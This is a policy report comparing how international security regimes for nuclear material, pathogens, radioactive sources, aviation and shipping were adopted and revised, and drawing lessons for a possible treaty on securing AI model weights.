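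In February 2001 a working group recommended a narrower amendment. According to NTI, an American nuclear security non-profit, the group excluded military material, mandatory international oversight, regular national reports and peer reviews. The wider expert meeting adopted the group's report that May, including its finding of "a clear need to strengthen the international physical protection regime".

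The attacks of 11 September 2001 therefore did not start the process, although NTI's history says they did. They probably increased support for it. Drafting began that December, and in 2004 France, Sweden and Britain, which had resisted a revision five years earlier, were among the 25 countries that proposed the amendment. But governments still did not restore the oversight and reporting that the working group had ruled out.

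Experts finished a draft in March 2003 with several clauses still in dispute. The most controversial clause exempted the official activities of armed forces. The Arms Control Association's *States Vow to Update Nuclear Materials Pact* reports that some governments feared it would excuse military attacks on civilian nuclear plants. China helped end the deadlock in January 2005 by proposing a compromise. The final text makes clear that the convention does not authorise force against civilian nuclear sites. Delegates from 89 countries adopted the amendment in July 2005.

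### Eleven years of ratification

The amendment could take effect only after two-thirds of the convention's parties had ratified it. In 2005 there were 112 parties, so it needed 75 ratifications. But new states kept joining the convention, and by 2016 the number required had risen to 102. NTI's lists show that at least 75 states had ratified the amendment by April 2014, so the increase added about two years.

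| Date | Ratifications |
|---|---|
| May 2010 | 36 |
| November 2010 | 42 |
| April 2013 | 67 |
| October 2015 | 89 |
| 8 April 2016 | 102 |

President Obama began the Nuclear Security Summits in April 2010, and more followed in 2012, 2014 and 2016. Each one called on states to ratify the amendment. The 2012 summit in Seoul aimed to bring it into force by 2014, but it did not take effect until 2016. The United States itself did not ratify it until July 2015.

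NTI's ratification dates give a rough measure of the summits' effect. An average of ten states a year ratified the amendment in 2008 and 2009, before the first summit, and 9.5 a year from 2010 to 2015. Then 12 states ratified between 10 February and 8 April 2016, six of them in three days around the final summit. At the earlier pace, those 12 would have taken about 15 months, so the last push probably brought the amendment into force about a year sooner. The summits may have had a larger effect than this, because without them ratification might have slowed once the keenest states had joined.

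The amendment took effect on 8 May 2016. It greatly widened what states must protect but barely changed the means of holding them to those obligations.

| Subject | Convention of 1979 | After the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian material | Guarded during international transport | Also guarded in domestic use, storage and transport |
| Nuclear facilities | No duty to protect | Duty to protect against sabotage |
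| Crimes | Theft, threats and harmful misuse | Also smuggling and attacks on facilities |
| Responsibility for security | Each state | Each state |
| International inspection | None | None |
| Penalty for a state that fails to comply | None | None |
| Military material | Excluded | Excluded |

The amended convention does not require states to follow INFCIRC/225. Its twelve principles, which experts compiled from the 1999 edition of INFCIRC/225, leave the details to each government. The amendment binds only the states that have ratified it. By April 2023, 132 states had done so, and a few more have joined since.

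### Why experts revised the advice

Experts have revised INFCIRC/225 five times. The reasons for the revisions after 1977 are on record, but the IAEA's own account gives none for the 1977 revision. Mangan and Kessler, two Americans who described the next revision, mention only the decade's general concern about attacks by non-state groups.

| Edition | Reason recorded at the time | From first expert meeting to publication |
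|---|---|---|
| 1977 | None found | Unknown |
| 1989 | The new convention, experience since 1977, and a wish to treat sabotage as seriously as theft | 8 months |
| 1993 | A request from the 1992 review conference to match the convention's categories and cover spent fuel and waste | 3 months |
| 1999 | New technology and changes in the threat | About 1 year |
| 2011 | Terrorism, the twelve principles, new methods, the IAEA's new series of guidance, and the time since the last review | Over 3 years |

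*Nuclear Security Recommendations on Physical Protection of Nuclear Material and Nuclear Facilities* (Matter, 2010) gives the reasons for the 2011 edition. Mangan and Kessler add that the 1989 edition followed changes in the understanding of the threat, defenders' equipment and the industry.

Most of these revisions responded to other documents or to the passage of time. Only the 2011 edition clearly owed much to a particular attack. Even after experts identified a gap, they did not always close it at the first opportunity. The committee that met in 1989 wanted theft and sabotage treated equally, but INFCIRC/225 had no full chapter on sabotage until 1999.

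A new edition can also be weaker in places. The 1993 edition encouraged armed guards, for example, but the 1999 edition dropped this and accepted unarmed guards if armed forces could reach the site in time to stop a theft. Bunn notes that Britain and Japan disliked having armed guards on site, so the change may be an example of the weak minimum standard that critics of a treaty fear.

### A described attacker and a fixed number

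The 1999 edition introduced the design basis threat, an official description of the attacker that a site must be able to withstand. This made the advice more durable because, after September 2001, a government could add suicide attackers to its description and require stronger defences without waiting for a new edition. Everton and colleagues observe that the draft of the 2011 edition did not use the word "terrorism", which they take as a sign that the 1999 approach was sound.

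Since 1977, states had been able to put highly radioactive material in a security category one level lower if it gave off more than 100 rads an hour at a distance of one metre. The rule assumed that the radiation would protect the material by disabling a thief, but this assumption fails if the thief is willing to die. The 2011 edition kept the threshold but advised states to think carefully before relying on it. Everton and colleagues thought this small change might have the greatest effect of any in the edition, because some sites would have to move material into a higher category and rebuild their security to match.

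This supports the design suggested earlier for weights, in which a treaty's main text would describe the attacker to defend against and a technical annex would list the controls. But the nuclear advice never set a minimum level of attacker that every country should defend against. Each government writes its own description of the attacker, so a government that sees no threat can justify weak defences.

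A 1997 survey of 19 countries, conducted before the 1999 edition of the rules, found that their threat assessments differed widely. Experts from ten countries reported a possible threat from terrorists seeking nuclear material, while five countries' experts reported a threat of ordinary theft and five reported a threat of sabotage. Only Russia and the United States reported all three. Japan had no specific measures against insiders, which one Japanese expert attributed partly to the country's social stability. A treaty on model weights would need to define a minimum threat that every country must defend against.

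### The revision due in 2029

The IAEA began considering another revision in 2019. It held three meetings with more than 100 participants from over 60 countries, and in December 2020 its guidance committee recommended a limited revision. The committee did not approve the project plan until late 2024.

That plan, IAEA's *Document Preparation Profile (DPP)* (2024), gives two reasons for the revision. Some definitions are unclear or conflict with those in related guidance, and parts of the text may need updating on computer security, insiders, new technology, emerging threats, and keeping sites secure during a pandemic or natural disaster. The drafters have until February 2027 to write the new edition. Governments will comment from July to October 2027, the committee is due to approve a final draft in June 2028, and the agency hopes to publish it in the second quarter of 2029.

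The process will have taken nearly ten years, more than half of them spent deciding whether and how to revise. The drafters are updating three related documents at the same time, which adds to the work.

Some experts want larger changes than the plan allows. NTI's *Modernizing IAEA Recommendations for a Changing Security Landscape* (2026) proposes that states set up dedicated programmes against insiders. It cites the 2014 sabotage of Belgium's Doel-4 reactor. Investigators never identified the culprit, but they found that two employees with access to vital systems had earlier left to fight for terrorist groups in Syria. NTI also points to a 2019 cyberattack on India's Kudankulam plant and to the use of drones against nuclear sites.

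In *Recommendations for the ongoing revision of IAEA NSS No 13*, Lackner prefers modest changes because governments can adopt them sooner. Some supply agreements require the parties to follow all future editions of INFCIRC/225, but many refer to a specific edition, and national regulators also have to rewrite their own rules. Lackner expects that countries might still be putting very ambitious changes into practice when the next revision begins. She therefore argues that new text should stay useful for at least ten years and so should describe emerging technology only in broad terms.

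INFCIRC/225 is influential because laws and contracts cite it, but those citations now make it harder to change. In its plan, the IAEA tells drafters to keep the revision limited because states value stability. Wider participation probably slows the work too. Twenty-one countries took part in the 1989 committee, while 44 attended the last technical meeting on the 2011 edition.

### The revision lags

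The revision lag is the time between the event or finding that shows a rule is inadequate and when a stronger rule takes effect. For INFCIRC/225, the lag in the table ends at publication, so it understates the delay wherever governments still had to change their laws or agreements.

| Event or finding | Correction | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Committee identifies changes needed, May 1989 | 1989 edition, December 1989 | 7 months |
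| Review conference asks for an update, October 1992 | 1993 edition, September 1993 | 11 months |
| Vehicle attacks in the United States, 1993 | Vehicle barriers in the 1999 edition | About 6 years |
| Russian review finds insiders behind known thefts, 1995 | Advice on insiders in the 2011 edition | About 16 years |
| Experts find a "clear need" for a stronger convention, May 2001 | Amendment in force, May 2016 | 15 years |
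| Terrorist attacks, September 2001 | 2011 edition, January 2011 | 9 years 4 months |
| Sabotage at Doel-4, 2014 | Next edition, planned for 2029 | About 15 years |
| Cyberattack at Kudankulam, 2019 | Next edition, planned for 2029 | About 10 years |

These figures depend on the choice of starting event. According to Harvard's Belfer Center, the 2011 edition was the first to recommend some protection against insiders and cyberattacks. The last two rows therefore measure how long it took to strengthen existing advice, not how long sites went without any.

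The two shortest lags followed requests from experts or treaty parties for fairly technical updates. Lags after attacks and thefts were much longer. Governments spent about four of the amendment's 15 years agreeing on a text and almost eleven ratifying it. A treaty on weights that needed ratification for every change would probably face similar delays, however quickly its experts worked.

National regulators could move faster than the IAEA. In 1993 a truck bomb exploded at the World Trade Center and a car crashed through the fences at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. That year the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted new rules to protect power reactors from truck bombs, according to the Arms Control Association's *Guarding Nuclear Reactors and Material From Terrorists and Thieves*. Critics later called the rules too weak, but the rules came six years before the IAEA's advice on vehicle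 barriers. Belgium tightened its defences after the Doel-4 sabotage by expanding surveillance and requiring two or three people to be present in more situations.

Nuclear operators can tolerate slow international rules more easily than AI developers could, because a thick wall remains useful for decades. A ten-year lag could make a detailed standard for protecting weights useless for most of the time it is in force.

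### Peer reviews

The convention has no inspectors, but since 1996 the IAEA has offered reviews by foreign experts to any state that asks. Romania, Bulgaria and Hungary received the first reviews. Richer countries often helped pay for improvements afterwards, which gave poorer countries a reason to invite the experts.

Bunn complained in 2000 that the IAEA's reviews had mostly gone to smaller and less wealthy states, and urged the United States to set an example by accepting one. Countries with larger nuclear industries later accepted reviews. Experts visited France in 2011 and returned in 2018 to see what it had done about their recommendations. The IAEA has carried out more than 100 reviews, over half of them since the 2011 edition.

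This growth shows that governments can let foreigners examine sensitive defences when the host decides whether to invite them and the report stays confidential. It is weaker evidence that reviews would work between rivals. A state can decline a review or ignore its advice, and the states with the worst security may be the least likely to request one.

### Whether security improved

It is hard to tell how much safer the rules have made nuclear material, because governments keep details of their defences secret and undetected thefts are not counted. The best public evidence concerns the amount of material left to steal. *Sustaining Nuclear Security in an Evolving World* (Neakrase, 2026) credits the summits with major progress, including the decision by 15 countries to eliminate their civilian stocks of material usable in weapons. Only two more countries have done so since 2016.

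Those removals improved security because material can't be stolen from a site that no longer holds it. They came mostly from political promises made at or around the summits. INFCIRC/225 contributed little, since it gives no explicit advice on reducing stocks of highly enriched uranium. The equivalent for model weights would be to keep fewer copies.

After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States also paid for better security at sites in Russia and its neighbours, but the work was slow. In 2000 Bunn reported that these countries held about 650,000 kilograms of weapons-usable material outside Russia's weapons, and that the US Energy Department considered only 50,000 kilograms in Russia adequately protected. The rules Russia adopted in 1997 were stricter than INFCIRC/225 in some respects, but many buildings still lacked equipment to detect someone carrying material out.

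Many countries also strengthened their national regulations during the summit years, and the 2011 edition encouraged operators to test their guards against mock attackers. The 2020 and 2023 editions of NTI's nuclear security index found that progress had slowed markedly. A group of senior officials meant to continue the summits' work became inactive during the pandemic, and in 2024 ministers at the IAEA's security conference failed for the first time to agree on a declaration.

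The record suggests that rules helped most when governments also supplied money and high-level attention. The amendment's entry into force did not sustain that attention by itself.

### Preparing for the 2027 review conference

After the 1992 review, the convention's parties did not hold another review conference until March 2022, when they met in Vienna weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. American officials condemned Russia's conduct at Ukrainian nuclear plants, but the parties still agreed on a final document setting priorities for nuclear security. A majority also asked the IAEA to convene another conference, which is due in 2027.

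Preparations include regional workshops led by NTI, where Neakrase works on nuclear policy. She wants the 2027 conference to encourage more states to join the amendment and more parties to report their laws under Article 14, the duty that most had neglected in 1998. She also wants the parties to agree to meet regularly, with each conference setting the date of the next. At present, another conference will be held only if a majority asks for one.

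Neakrase wants the parties to reaffirm that the amended convention is adequate, and does not propose inspections or penalties. She suggests that if the parties cannot reach consensus, smaller groups of countries make joint commitments, as they did at the summits. In one of these, more than 30 countries promised to set up programmes against insider threats, which went further than the advice in the 2011 edition of INFCIRC/225. That commitment took a few years to organise, while the next edition of INFCIRC/225 will not appear until 2029 at the earliest.

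## How rules for pathogens, radioactive sources, aviation and shipping were formed and revised

The amendment to the nuclear material convention took almost eleven years to get enough ratifications. Governments dealing with other dangers found ways to avoid such a delay. The Security Council bound every UN member in a single vote. Without a treaty, the World Health Organization (WHO) persuaded laboratories to give up their smallpox virus. In aviation and shipping, new rules take effect on a set date unless enough governments object.

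### Resolution 1540

In September 2003 President George W. Bush asked the Security Council to make all states outlaw the spread of weapons of mass destruction and secure the materials for them. In February 2004 the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan confessed to passing nuclear technology to other countries, which made the request more urgent. Existing treaties mostly restrained governments and did little about smugglers, companies or terrorists.

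According to *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst, 2004), the United States and Britain discussed the first drafts between themselves, then brought in China, France and Russia. The Council's ten other members saw the text only after those five had agreed on it. On 22 April 2004 the Council held an unusual open meeting at which more than 30 other governments commented. The Council changed the text very little afterwards. On 28 April, about seven months after Bush's speech, it unanimously adopted the resolution, which no state had to ratify.

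Several governments disliked the Council making general law for all states. It normally responds to particular crises and had made such law only once before, against terrorism in September 2001. India objected to fifteen states legislating for everyone. Some speakers would have preferred a treaty but accepted that negotiating one could take years. Pakistan feared that the resolution might justify military force, and Britain and the United States assured the meeting that it would not. China had already secured the removal of a clause on stopping suspect ships. These concessions on enforcement helped the sponsors win a unanimous vote.

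Paragraph 3 of the UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540* (2004) requires "appropriate effective" measures but does not define them. The preamble mentions measures that the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material requires and others that a voluntary code on radioactive sources recommends. But a state outside the convention does not have to adopt either set of measures.

Compliance checks are also weak. States had six months to send a first report to a committee of the Council's members, which decides by consensus. Under the 1540 Committee's *Guidelines for Reporting*, each state chooses the format and contents of its report. The committee compiles a table of each country's laws, but the 1540 Committee's *1540 Matrices* says these tables are "not a tool for measuring compliance". A government with poor security therefore risks little more than embarrassment over a blank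 entry in its table.

By the end of 2022, fewer than ten of the UN's 193 members had still not reported. The measures that governments had put into law varied widely, and the committee has tended to find fewer for biological materials than for nuclear ones. Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst had predicted that poorer countries would lack the money and staff to comply, and that some other governments would lack the will. The committee has also struggled to keep to its timetable. In 2021 and early 2022 the Council twice renewed the committee's mandate for less than a year, the second time so that it could finish an overdue review (1540 Committee).

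Resolution 1540 might already apply to some model weights. It covers "related materials", which include technology that is on national control lists and could be used to design or produce nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Closed weights were on the American list from January 2025 until November 2026, and some frontier models could help with such weapons. But the resolution does not specify whose list counts, and Pakistan said in 2004 that it would not automatically accept lists drawn up by groups it had not joined. No government appears to have argued that the resolution covers weights. Even if it did, a state would only have to give them "appropriate effective" protection.

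### Smallpox virus in two laboratories

Only two laboratories, one American and one Russian, officially hold live smallpox virus, and WHO inspects both. This makes smallpox the closest match to frontier weights, which only a handful of companies hold.

Seventy-five laboratories had the smallpox virus in 1975. WHO began trying to reduce that number the next year, as the eradication campaign neared its end. In 1978 the virus killed a photographer who worked at a medical school in Birmingham, England. She had infected her mother, who survived. According to *Post-eradication operations*, a chapter in WHO's history of the campaign, that outbreak and the May 1980 declaration that smallpox had been eradicated gave other laboratories a strong reason to destroy their stocks or hand them over. Seven laboratories had the virus in December 1979, and four had it at the end of 1981.

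WHO had no power to seize stocks of smallpox virus, but the World Health Assembly, in which all WHO member states vote, endorsed a recommendation that no more than four approved centres keep them. Scientists from other laboratories could apply to work at those centres, but none had done so by 1986.

Apart from the two final sites, South Africa kept its smallpox stocks the longest. It was politically isolated and feared it could not diagnose a suspected case without the virus for comparison. Diagnosis was the only use its laboratory wanted the virus for, and WHO won agreement by providing a safe substitute. Keith Dumbell, a British scientist, supplied cloned fragments of the virus's DNA, which can be used for diagnosis but cannot reproduce. South Africa's health minister destroyed the stocks in December 1983 while Dumbell watched.

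Persuasion has not eliminated the last stocks of smallpox virus, which two countries still hold. In 1986 WHO's expert committee advised destroying them, since researchers could use the cloned DNA instead. In 2002 the World Health Assembly authorised "further, temporary, retention" for research (World Health Assembly, *Smallpox eradication* (2002)). In 2007 it put off setting a destruction date for another four years (CIDRAP News, *WHO postpones smallpox virus destruction by 4 years* (2007)).

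### Inspections between rivals

WHO has inspected laboratories holding variola virus, which causes smallpox, since 1978. In a 2007 resolution, the World Health Assembly told WHO to inspect the two remaining sites every two years and to publish the reports after removing sensitive details (WHO's *Variola virus repository safety inspections*).

WHO (2018) describes a visit in May 2017, when a team of international experts spent five days at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta. Two representatives of the Russian laboratory came as observers but had to leave while the team discussed its findings and presented them to the Americans. Both laboratories had agreed in advance on a scale running from praise for good practice to faults needing immediate correction. Two inspectors entered the long-term store. The team also checked the inventory and chose an archived security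 video to see whether staff followed the written procedure for moving material.

The inspectors found nothing that needed immediate correction, but they kept open a complaint from the previous visit about incomplete training records. They gave CDC 30 days to produce a plan for the remaining problems. WHO accepted no responsibility for the laboratory's security, which stayed with CDC. The visit took place during annual maintenance, so the inspectors could enter areas that were normally closed to them but saw nobody working with the virus.

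Inspections have repeatedly fallen behind their two-year schedule. According to WHO's *Biosafety inspection reports*, inspectors left the Russian site in February 2019 and did not return until October 2023. The American site went three years without a visit between 2019 and 2022, and more than three between 2009 and 2012. The pandemic probably explains much of the delay after 2019.

The arrangement has nevertheless continued despite very bad relations between its members. WHO inspected the Russian site in 2023 and again in November 2025, during the war in Ukraine. The United States left WHO on 22 January 2026 (CDC's *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026)). Members of the U.S. Senate (2026) warned in a letter that leaving increased the danger to Americans, because WHO sets the standards for both sites and runs the inspections. WHO's team still inspected Atlanta that spring and again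 found nothing requiring immediate correction (WHO (2026)). Governments that distrust each other can evidently still let foreign experts into a sensitive site, at least when there are only two sites and both sides are treated the same.

The inspections cover only the stocks that governments declare. In 2014, workers found six forgotten vials of smallpox from the 1950s in a Maryland laboratory (Asher, 2026, *6 forgotten smallpox samples have been found in a US lab*). Secret stocks are a worse problem. Ken Alibek, a senior official in the Soviet biological weapons programme who moved to the United States in 1992, said that the Soviet Union had produced smallpox virus for weapons in the 1980s. WHO was inspecting the official stocks in Moscow during those years. Similarly, an inspector who confirmed that a developer was guarding its registered weights would not learn whether an army base held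 a copy.

Guarding the vials also matters less now that scientists can build viruses from published genetic sequences. In 2018 Canadian researchers reported that they had made horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from DNA ordered by post for about $100,000. Open-weight models similarly make guarding closed weights matter less.

No comparable system exists for other dangerous pathogens. After the SARS virus infected laboratory workers in 2003 and 2004, the Assembly adopted a resolution on laboratory safety in 2005. A broader resolution in 2024 asked WHO to develop global baseline standards for safety and security. Asked about obstacles, WHO's members mentioned weak national rules and the lack of common standards (WHO's *Progress reports*). Thousands of laboratories need these pathogens for ordinary work, so WHO can't gather them at two sites.

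### The code on radioactive sources

Hospitals use strong radioactive sources to treat cancer, and factories use them to inspect welds and sterilise equipment. Most cannot fuel a nuclear bomb, so the nuclear material convention does not cover them, but a thief could scatter their contents with ordinary explosives. In 1987 the source in an abandoned cancer-treatment machine killed four people in Goiânia, Brazil, after scavengers took the machine apart.

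Accidents of this kind led the IAEA to issue a voluntary code of conduct in 2000 that dealt mainly with safety. After the attacks of September 2001, governments worried more about deliberate theft. Experts rewrote the code to cover security in much more detail, and the agency's board approved the new version in September 2003. Under the code, each state should have a regulator, keep a register of the most dangerous sources and protect them against theft. Under guidance added in 2004, exporters should check that a buyer has permission to hold the source.

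The code is not legally binding, but governments can pledge political support by writing to the agency's director general. By August 2025, 153 states had done so (IAEA). Supplementary guidance on disused sources, which owners are more likely to neglect, had 75 pledges at one count (IAEA). Governments meet every three years to compare progress, but no inspector checks whether they have kept their pledges.

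Some governments made similar rules compulsory at home. The European Union adopted a directive on high-activity sources in December 2003, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission issued permanent security rules in 2013. Other countries still lack binding rules. NTI (2023) warns that where the law does not require adequate protection, barriers to a determined terrorist "remain frighteningly low".

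Thefts and losses continue, though nobody knows how many the code has prevented. The IAEA's incident database, which also covers nuclear material, received 236 reports in 2025, up from 147 the year before. Only 34 of the 145 participating states sent any, so the increase may partly reflect more reporting. American Nuclear Society's *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026) adds that thieves may want the devices for resale or scrap, which would mean that many of them are not the attackers the 2003 revision was meant to stop.

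The Seoul pledge on unreleased weights is voluntary, like the code, but companies made it. A similar code for governments could commit them to pass national laws, and officials could probably agree on one within a year or two. Judging by this record, many governments would sign, but those with the weakest security could do so without changing anything.

### Annex 17 and the aviation council

Hijackers attacked airliners more than 80 times in 1969. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, could already respond quickly because the Chicago Convention of 1944 lets ICAO's governing Council adopt technical standards by a two-thirds vote and place them in annexes to the treaty. A standard takes effect after at least three months unless a majority of member states object, which today means 97 of 193.

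The Council adopted Annex 17, on security, in March 1974. It took legal effect that August, and states had to apply it from February 1975. The annex requires each government to have a security programme and a responsible authority, to screen passengers and bags, and to control access to aircraft.

A state that can't or won't meet a standard may notify ICAO of a "difference" and follow its own rule. This makes the annexes less binding than they look but easier to adopt, because a government that dislikes one standard can opt out without blocking it for everyone else.

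ICAO has amended the annex many times, often soon after an attack. In June 1985 a bomb destroyed an Air India flight over the Atlantic. The bomb was in a suitcase whose owner had checked it in but never boarded. The Council adopted an amendment that December, and international rules came to require airlines to leave such bags behind or put them through other security checks. In December 1988 a bomb in another unaccompanied suitcase brought down Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland. Pan Am had relied on the alternative the rules allowed, X-raying transferred bags at Frankfurt instead of matching them to passengers, but X-ray machines of the time were poor at finding plastic explosive.

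Lockerbie also allows an unusually direct comparison of two legal routes, because both followed the same attack and went through the same organisation, ICAO. The Council adopted another amendment to Annex 17 in June 1989, and states had to apply it five months later, in November. In March 1991, governments adopted a separate ICAO treaty requiring manufacturers to add a detectable chemical to plastic explosives, but it did not have enough ratifications to enter into force until June 1998, more than seven years later.

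The Council adopted a further amendment less than three months after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The amendment extended the standards to domestic flights, which all four hijacked flights had been, and strengthened rules on cockpits and access to aircraft. States had to apply it from July 2002.

The Council also made security audits compulsory. ICAO had previously assessed a country's security only on request. The compulsory audits began in 2002 and had covered 181 states by the end of 2007. Auditors examine a government's laws and its oversight of airports, then visit an airport to see whether the system works. The state must produce a plan to correct any failings. ICAO keeps the detailed reports confidential but gives other members limited information about the results, including warnings about serious unresolved problems. These audits go well beyond the nuclear field's voluntary reviews,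 though they began 28 years after the annex was adopted.

Binding rules on computer security took longer to adopt than those on passenger screening. The council has the power to act in months, but it can take years to agree that a newer threat needs a binding standard. It recommended protection against cyberattacks in the annex from 2011 but did not make this a binding standard until 2018.

### Tacit acceptance in shipping

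The International Maritime Organization (IMO) learned from its own failed amendments how slow ratification can be. Its main safety treaty, SOLAS, once required two-thirds of the parties to formally accept each amendment, and none of the amendments the IMO adopted between 1966 and 1973 ever reached that threshold. Few governments were strongly opposed, but most had no particular reason to hurry.

The 1974 version of the treaty introduced tacit acceptance, under which a government counts as having accepted an amendment to the technical rules unless it objects by a deadline. The amendment fails only if more than a third of the parties object, or if the objectors' merchant fleets make up at least half of the world's tonnage.

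Suppose a treaty has 60 parties, of which 15 want an amendment, 5 oppose it and 40 are largely indifferent. Under the old rule, the amendment needs 40 acceptances, so it can't take effect until 25 of the indifferent governments accept it. Under tacit acceptance, it takes effect on the set date unless at least 21 governments object, and only 5 do.

The IMO used this procedure after the attacks of September 2001, when governments feared that terrorists might use a ship as a weapon or smuggle weapons in by sea. Its Assembly ordered a security review that November, and a conference adopted the International Ship and Port Facility Security Code on 12 December 2002. The deadline for objections was 1 January 2004, and the code took effect on 1 July 2004, less than 19 months after its adoption and 34 months after the attacks.

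The code applies to passenger ships and cargo ships of at least 500 gross tonnage on international voyages, and to the ports that serve them. Each ship and port facility must have an assessment of its weaknesses, a security plan and an officer responsible for carrying out the plan. Governments set one of three alert levels, and the plan specifies what to do at each. Part A is binding, while Part B gives guidance on how to comply. The EU made much of Part B compulsory for its own ships and ports in 2004.

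Preparations were still unfinished when the code took effect. According to the IMO's figures, about 86 per cent of ships had their certificates by then, but governments had approved security plans for only about 69 per cent of declared port facilities. The fixed date evidently prompted most of the industry to act, although an approved plan did not guarantee that a port was secure in practice.

Governments enforce the code, and the IMO sends no inspectors of its own. The country where a ship is registered approves its plan and issues the certificate, or hires a private company to do so. Officials in any port the ship visits can check the certificate and, if they have clear grounds to doubt the ship's security, inspect it, delay it, detain it or refuse it entry. Shipowners therefore have a commercial reason to comply even if their own government is lax. The United States also sends its Coast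 Guard to assess foreign ports, with their governments' agreement, and can impose conditions on ships arriving from ports it finds inadequate.

Tacit acceptance allows amendments but does not oblige anyone to propose them. When cyberattacks on shipping became a concern, the IMO left the binding part of the code unchanged. In 2017 it instead encouraged governments to make shipping companies address the risk in their existing safety systems from 2021.

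### Comparing the routes

The table counts months from the adoption of a text to the date when states had to apply it.

| Rules | Cause | Legal route | Months to legal effect | Means of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution 1540 | Fear of terrorists obtaining weapons of mass destruction; nuclear smuggling | Security Council decision binding all UN members | 0 | States' own reports |
| Smallpox stocks | Eradication; the 1978 Birmingham outbreak | Assembly recommendations and voluntary transfer | Not binding; 43 months from endorsement to two sites | WHO inspections, meant to be every two years |
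| Radioactive sources code | Accidents, then September 2001 | Voluntary code with political pledges | Not binding | Meetings to compare progress |
| Annex 17 | Hijackings | Council vote, unless a majority of states object | 11 for the first edition, 7 for the 2001 amendment | Compulsory ICAO audits since 2002 |
| Ship and port security code | September 2001 | Tacit acceptance | 19 | Certificates and inspections in port |

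The amendment to the nuclear material convention took 130 months on the same measure.

Aviation and shipping rules work in large part because countries control access to their airports and ports. An airliner has to land and a cargo ship has to unload, so the destination country can refuse one that breaks the rules. Model weights, however, can stay in one building while customers around the world use the model. A government could bar its companies from using a model whose developer lacked a security certificate, but this would not affect a model kept for internal research. The best equivalent to a port is the data centre. Countries could agree that no developer may send weights to a data centre abroad without a valid certificate, and that no certified data centre may accept weights from an uncertified developer.

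Several features of the smallpox system depend on the virus being a physical object. Dumbell could watch the South Africans destroy their vials, but nobody watching a developer delete a file can know it was the last copy. The virus can sit untouched in a freezer for years, whereas a developer keeps its best model in constant use. Similar custody would suit retired models, or dangerous ones that a company has decided not to run.

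WHO's procedure for visits could carry over more easily. The United States and China could accept the same team, a scale for rating faults agreed in advance, and observers from the other side who leave before the confidential discussion. They would have to keep the observers further from the defences than WHO does, because a network's layout is more useful to an attacker than a freezer room's. Auditing the national regulator first, as ICAO does, would also limit what foreigners learned about any one company.

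Tacit acceptance doesn't depend on what the rules protect, so it would fit the technical annex suggested earlier for a weights treaty, where the list of controls needs frequent revision. But negotiators would have to decide who could block a change. If they copied the shipping rule and replaced tonnage with computing power, the United States could block any amendment alone, since by one estimate it has about three-quarters of the world's AI capacity. If every state counted equally, countries without a frontier developer could impose expensive controls on the two that have the leading ones. The treaty could address this by allowing opt-outs like ICAO's "differences", provided that a government opting out of a control has to tell the others and show that it uses something equally strong.

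None of this helps until a parent treaty exists. The 1974 version of SOLAS, which introduced tacit acceptance, did not take effect until May 1980 because it first needed ratification by 25 states with at least half of the world's merchant tonnage. A weights treaty could require far fewer ratifications. If it took effect once the United States and China had ratified it, it would cover most of the leading developers from the start, and other countries could join later.

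## What would trigger adoption or revision

A treaty on weights might need ratification only by the United States and China, but they would first need a reason to negotiate one. Many people believe governments adopt security rules only after a disaster. If so, rules for weights would come after someone had stolen a frontier model and done great harm with it, when nobody could get the copies back.

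### Four kinds of trigger

Four kinds of event lead governments to adopt or revise security rules. The first is a disaster that kills people or does very large damage. The second is a near miss or exposed weakness that shows a disaster could happen. The third is a change in technology that weakens old defences or makes what they protect more dangerous. The fourth is a scheduled review, which makes governments reconsider the rules on a fixed date, whatever has happened since the last one.

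| Trigger | Case | What followed | Time until it applied or appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disaster | Lockerbie bombing, 1988 | Aviation security amendment | 11 months |
| Disaster | Attacks of September 2001 | Ship and port security code | 34 months |
| Disaster | Goiânia radiation accident, 1987 | Voluntary code on radioactive sources | About 13 years |
| Exposed weakness | A. Q. Khan's confession, 2004 | Resolution 1540 | Under 3 months |
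| Exposed weakness | Russian review of nuclear thefts, 1995 | Non-binding advice on insiders | About 16 years |
| Change in technology | Growing risk of cyberattacks on aviation | Recommendation in 2011, binding standard in 2018 | 7 years from recommendation to standard |
| Scheduled review | Nuclear material convention's conference, 1992 | New edition of INFCIRC/225, no change to the treaty | 11 months |

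Governments can adopt binding rules before a disaster occurs. The Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 although no terrorist had used a nuclear weapon, and the United States had asked for it five months before A. Q. Khan confessed to sharing nuclear technology. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) describes a slower example. Governments signed the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer in 1985 without binding emissions cuts, then added them two years later in the Montreal Protocol. They acted on scientific evidence, before ozone loss had caused a recognisable disaster.

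The record better supports a weaker claim, that disasters make governments act faster. But the legal procedure matters at least as much, as the fast and slow responses to Lockerbie showed. Much of the evidence also comes from the attacks of September 2001, which led to the ship code, an aviation amendment and the stricter code on radioactive sources. So the record contains fewer independent disasters than the number of new rules suggests.

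Some shocks produced no binding rule, or none for decades. The SARS infections in laboratories led to no compulsory standard, and the American blackout of 1965 led to an enforceable one only after 40 years. Such cases are probably more common than they seem, because historians of security rules usually start with a rule and then look for its cause.

AI has already had a security incident that could have prompted binding standards. TIME's *Exclusive Report* described an April 2025 study by the consultancy Gladstone AI, which had learned from officials and data-centre operators of an attack in which someone stole intellectual property from a top American company's AI data centre. In another case, an attempt to disable a single component could have closed a similar site for months. Gladstone said that the full study had circulated inside the White House. In May, the Commerce Department announced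 that it would rescind the only federal security conditions on model weights.

### Which AI event would lead to a rule

A confirmed theft of model weights by a state would probably lead to sanctions and stricter national law before a treaty. The closest precedent is the US-China pledge of 2015, which followed American indictments and the threat of sanctions. In that pledge, neither government promised to make its own companies protect their secrets.

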